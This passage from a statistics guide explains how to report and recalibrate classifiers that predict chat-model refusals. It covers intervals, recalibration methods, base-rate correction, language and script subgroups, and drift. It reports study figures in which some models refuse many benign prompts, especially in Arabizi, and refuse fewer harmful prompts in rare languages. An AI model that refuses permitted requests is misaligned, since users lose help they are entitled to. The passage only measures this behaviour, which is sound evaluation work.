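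Wide intervals for individual models don't show that the models are equally good. *DiagnosticIQ* concludes from its design effect that three leading models are not statistically separable, but those models answered the same questions. As *Who Gets Named* explains, shared prompts make comparisons between models more precise, so applying the design effect for a single model's score would adjust the interval for their difference in the wrong direction. The right test is a bootstrap that resamples whole families and recalculates the difference between models each time. *evalci* (2026) is a free Python library that calculates clustered and paired intervals.

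For AUROC, DeLong's method gives a standard error without resampling. For each refused prompt, calculate the share of answered prompts that it outscores. For each answered prompt, calculate the share of refused prompts that outscore it. Ties count half in both. The variance of AUROC is then

variance of the refused prompts' shares / number refused + variance of the answered prompts' shares / number answered

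In the example, the variance is 0.0405/210 + 0.0275/790 = 0.00023, which gives a standard error of 0.015 and a 95% interval from 0.826 to 0.885. The refused prompts contribute 85% of the variance, so adding more of them would narrow the interval far more than adding answered prompts. To compare two classifiers, the team applies the same formula to the differences between their shares. The standard version of the formula assumes independent prompts, so the team again needs the bootstrap when the data contain paraphrase families.

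### Reporting recalibration

If the team adjusted the scores, readers need to know the method, the number and source of the prompts used to fit it, and the results before and after on fresh prompts. The three common methods differ in how many numbers they fit. Temperature scaling divides the log odds by one number, T. Logistic scaling, also called Platt scaling, fits two:

new log odds = a + b × old log odds

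Isotonic regression fits any curve that never falls. All three can be fitted to the 1,000-prompt example:

| Original score | Temperature scaling | Logistic scaling | Isotonic regression (observed rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Temperature scaling helps little here because the classifier overpredicts refusal across the whole scale. The best temperature, 0.83, pushes scores away from 0.5, which improves the low scores but worsens the high ones, so ECE falls only from 0.11 to 0.09. Temperature scaling worked much better on the overconfident models in *Safety-Flag*. Logistic scaling corrects the example almost perfectly, with a = −0.87 and b = 1.04, because a can shift every score in the same direction. Logistic scaling would leave errors if, for example,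 the scores were correct below 0.5 and too high above it. Isotonic regression could correct those errors, but not a refusal rate that falls as the score rises.

Flexible methods need more data, and temperature scaling needs the least. With 175 prompts in the same mix as the example, the 95% interval for the logistic curve at a score of 0.5 would run from 0.21 to 0.40. Only 17 or 18 of those prompts would score 0.5, and their observed refusal rate could easily be from 0.09 to 0.51. If the logistic curve has the right shape, isotonic regression would need up to five times as many prompts for the same precision, because it relies mainly on such local rates.

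Results on the fitting data look too good because recalibration also fits the random errors in that data. Suppose the example's refusal rates are the true ones, and the team replaces each score with the rate observed among 100 prompts. On average, the Brier score falls from 0.122 to 0.099 on those 100 prompts but only to 0.115 on new ones, so about two thirds of the apparent gain is not real. With 50 prompts there would be no real gain. Even AUROC can rise on the fitting data, because isotonic regression merges bins that are out of order. If the refusal counts at 0.5 and 0.7 were swapped, for example, merging those two bins would raise AUROC from 0.844 to 0.850.

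*RISA* shows how to separate these steps. For each chat model, it trains a classifier to predict whether a prompt should be refused, fits logistic scaling on 175 prompts, sets its thresholds on another 175, and tests the system on 800 more. The thresholds for enforcing a refusal range from 0.63 to 0.70 across the three models. *RISA* sets them so that, on average, at most 5% of benign prompts should score above them, but each threshold depends on very few prompts. If all 75 benign prompts in the threshold set have scores, the threshold lies just above the third-highest score. By chance, the true share of benign prompts above it could be from about 1% to 9%, so the report should give the error rate on the test prompts as well as the target.

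### Correcting for a known change in the base rate

A score calibrated on a test set with many refusals will predict too many where refusals are rare. If the scores of refused prompts keep the same distribution, and so do those of answered prompts, the team can correct for this without new labels. By Bayes' rule, the odds of refusal at a given score are

odds at that score = base-rate odds × (frequency of the score among refusals / frequency among answers)

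Only the base-rate odds change, so

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

If the base rate falls from 21% to 2%, the base-rate odds fall from 0.21/0.79 = 0.266 to 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204, so the multiplier is 0.0768. A recalibrated probability of 0.80 has odds of 4. The new odds are 4 × 0.0768 = 0.307, and the new probability is 0.307/1.307 = 0.23. This matches the precision calculated earlier for the top threshold at 2% refusals. The correction works only on calibrated probabilities. If the team applied it to the original score of 0.9, the result would be 0.41.

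The same correction applies to *RISA*'s scores, which *RISA* calibrated on a set of prompts that was 57% harmful. In traffic with 1% harmful prompts, a score of 0.70 would correspond to about a 2% chance of harm, not 70%. The thresholds could still work as intended, because *RISA* sets them by the error rate within each class.

A lower base rate does not always require a correction. The earlier reweighting of the example lowered the base rate to 7.4% but left the refusal rate at each score unchanged, so a recalibrated score of 0.80 would still be right, and the formula would wrongly reduce it to 0.55. Labelling a small sample of high-scoring prompts from the new traffic can show whether the correction is needed.

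### Checks by language, subgroup and time

A score that is too high for one group and too low for another can still look calibrated overall, because the errors cancel out. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) measured refusals by three open models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in languages common on the web, such as English and Japanese, but only 43.9% in rare ones, such as Amharic and Khmer. If a test set had equal numbers of harmful prompts from the two groups, a score that predicted a 66% chance of refusal for every prompt would look calibrated overall, but it would be 22 points too low for the common languages and 22 points too high for the rare ones.

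Thresholds may also need to change between languages. Aziz and colleagues calculated a harm score from the models' internal states. The score separated harmful from harmless prompts in most of the rare languages, with AUROCs mostly above 0.85, but harmful prompts scored lower than they did in common languages. They also trained a classifier on such signals to decide when to push a model towards refusal. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts in rare languages was 26.6 percentage points without this intervention. The gap fell to 19.0 points when they trained and calibrated the classifier on common languages alone, but rose to 41.5 points when they added 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each target language.

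Judge errors can distort these comparisons too. In a human check of 600 replies in the rare languages, the judge correctly identified 114 of 127 refusals but labelled 32 of 473 answers as refusals. The usual correction for judge error lowers the refusal rate for harmless prompts in these languages from 9.8% to about 4% and barely changes the rate for harmful prompts. The correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for both kinds of prompt.

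Changing the script can have as much effect as changing the language. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* tested the same prompts in Modern Standard Arabic and in Arabizi, which is Arabic typed in Latin letters.

| Model | Benign refused, standard Arabic | Benign refused, Arabizi | Harmful refused, standard Arabic | Harmful refused, Arabizi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 10.8% | 45.0% | 94.8% | 70.0% |
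| Llama 3 8B | 16.0% | 49.6% | 94.3% | 83.8% |
| Fanar 9B | 5.8% | 3.3% | 93.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.0% | 8.3% | 88.6% | 30.0% |

Across all 730 prompts, switching to Arabizi raised ALLaM's refusal rate from 35% to 52% and lowered Qwen's from 28% to 15%, so no single adjustment for Arabizi could be right for both models. Some of the change may come from errors by the judge, which was right on 77.5% of Arabizi replies and at least 87.5% of replies in every other form. The Arabizi prompts were also machine-written, and reviewers found 8 of 30 unnatural or invalid, so real users' messages might give different rates.

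The team should choose its subgroups before looking at the results and give the number of prompts in each. On average, one subgroup in 20 will fall outside its 95% interval by chance.

Calibration can also become outdated. GPT-4 Turbo's refusal rate in the public chat logs tripled between November 2023 and March 2024, so a forecast fitted to the early months could have been far too low by the spring. A simple check is to compare predicted and actual refusals each month. If a recalibrated classifier predicts 210 refusals among 1,000 independent prompts in the example's mix, chance variation should leave the actual number between about 190 and 230 in 95% of months. When the provider updates the model, the team can send the same prompts to both versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adds a useful control by first comparing two samples from the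 same model to see how much they differ by chance.

### A sample report

The last column of this results table for the 1,000-prompt example estimates performance in real traffic, using the earlier weights, under which 90% of requests score 0.1.

| Measure | Test set | 95% interval | Real traffic, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 0.21 | 0.19 to 0.24 | 0.07 |
| ECE, one bin per score | 0.11 | 0.09 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
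| Brier score | 0.122 | 0.110 to 0.134 | 0.058 |
| Brier skill score | 0.26 | 0.18 to 0.35 | 0.15 |
| AUROC | 0.856 | 0.826 to 0.885 | 0.73 |
| Average precision, refusals positive | 0.61 | 0.54 to 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Recall at a threshold of 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.70 to 0.81 | 0.43 |
| False-positive rate at 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.15 to 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Precision at 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.48 to 0.59 | 0.53 |

The intervals are large-sample approximations for prompts with the test set's mix of scores. The text beside the table and the reliability diagram might read as follows, with invented details of the test:

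> The score is a classifier's predicted probability that the chat model will refuse a prompt. It does not affect the model's decision. We drew 1,000 unrelated prompts from March traffic, oversampling those that scored 0.3 or more, and sent each one once to the March version of the model at temperature 0.7. Two people read every reply and counted partial answers as answers. The model refused 210 prompts. The classifier predicted 320 refusals and overpredicted refusal at every score, and we have not recalibrated it. It ranked refused prompts above answered ones in 86% of pairs. At our threshold of 0.4 for sending prompts to a human, it finds 76% of the refusals in the test set but probably fewer than half of those in real traffic. The second estimate is imprecise because it depends heavily on 20 refusals among the prompts that scored 0.1.

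A misleading report could describe the same data in one sentence:

> Refusals rise perfectly with predicted risk (Spearman correlation 1.0), and the classifier separates refusals from answers well (AUROC 0.86).

Both figures are correct, but a reader would probably take a score of 0.5 to mean a 50% chance of refusal, when the model refused only 30% of those prompts. The reader might also mistake the correlation of 1.0 for a strong relationship, or the AUROC for the share of correct forecasts. At the threshold of 0.4, 81% of forecasts are correct, compared with 79% if every forecast were "answered". An operator who relied on this sentence could deploy the classifier without recalibrating it, expecting it to catch most refusals, when it would miss more than half.
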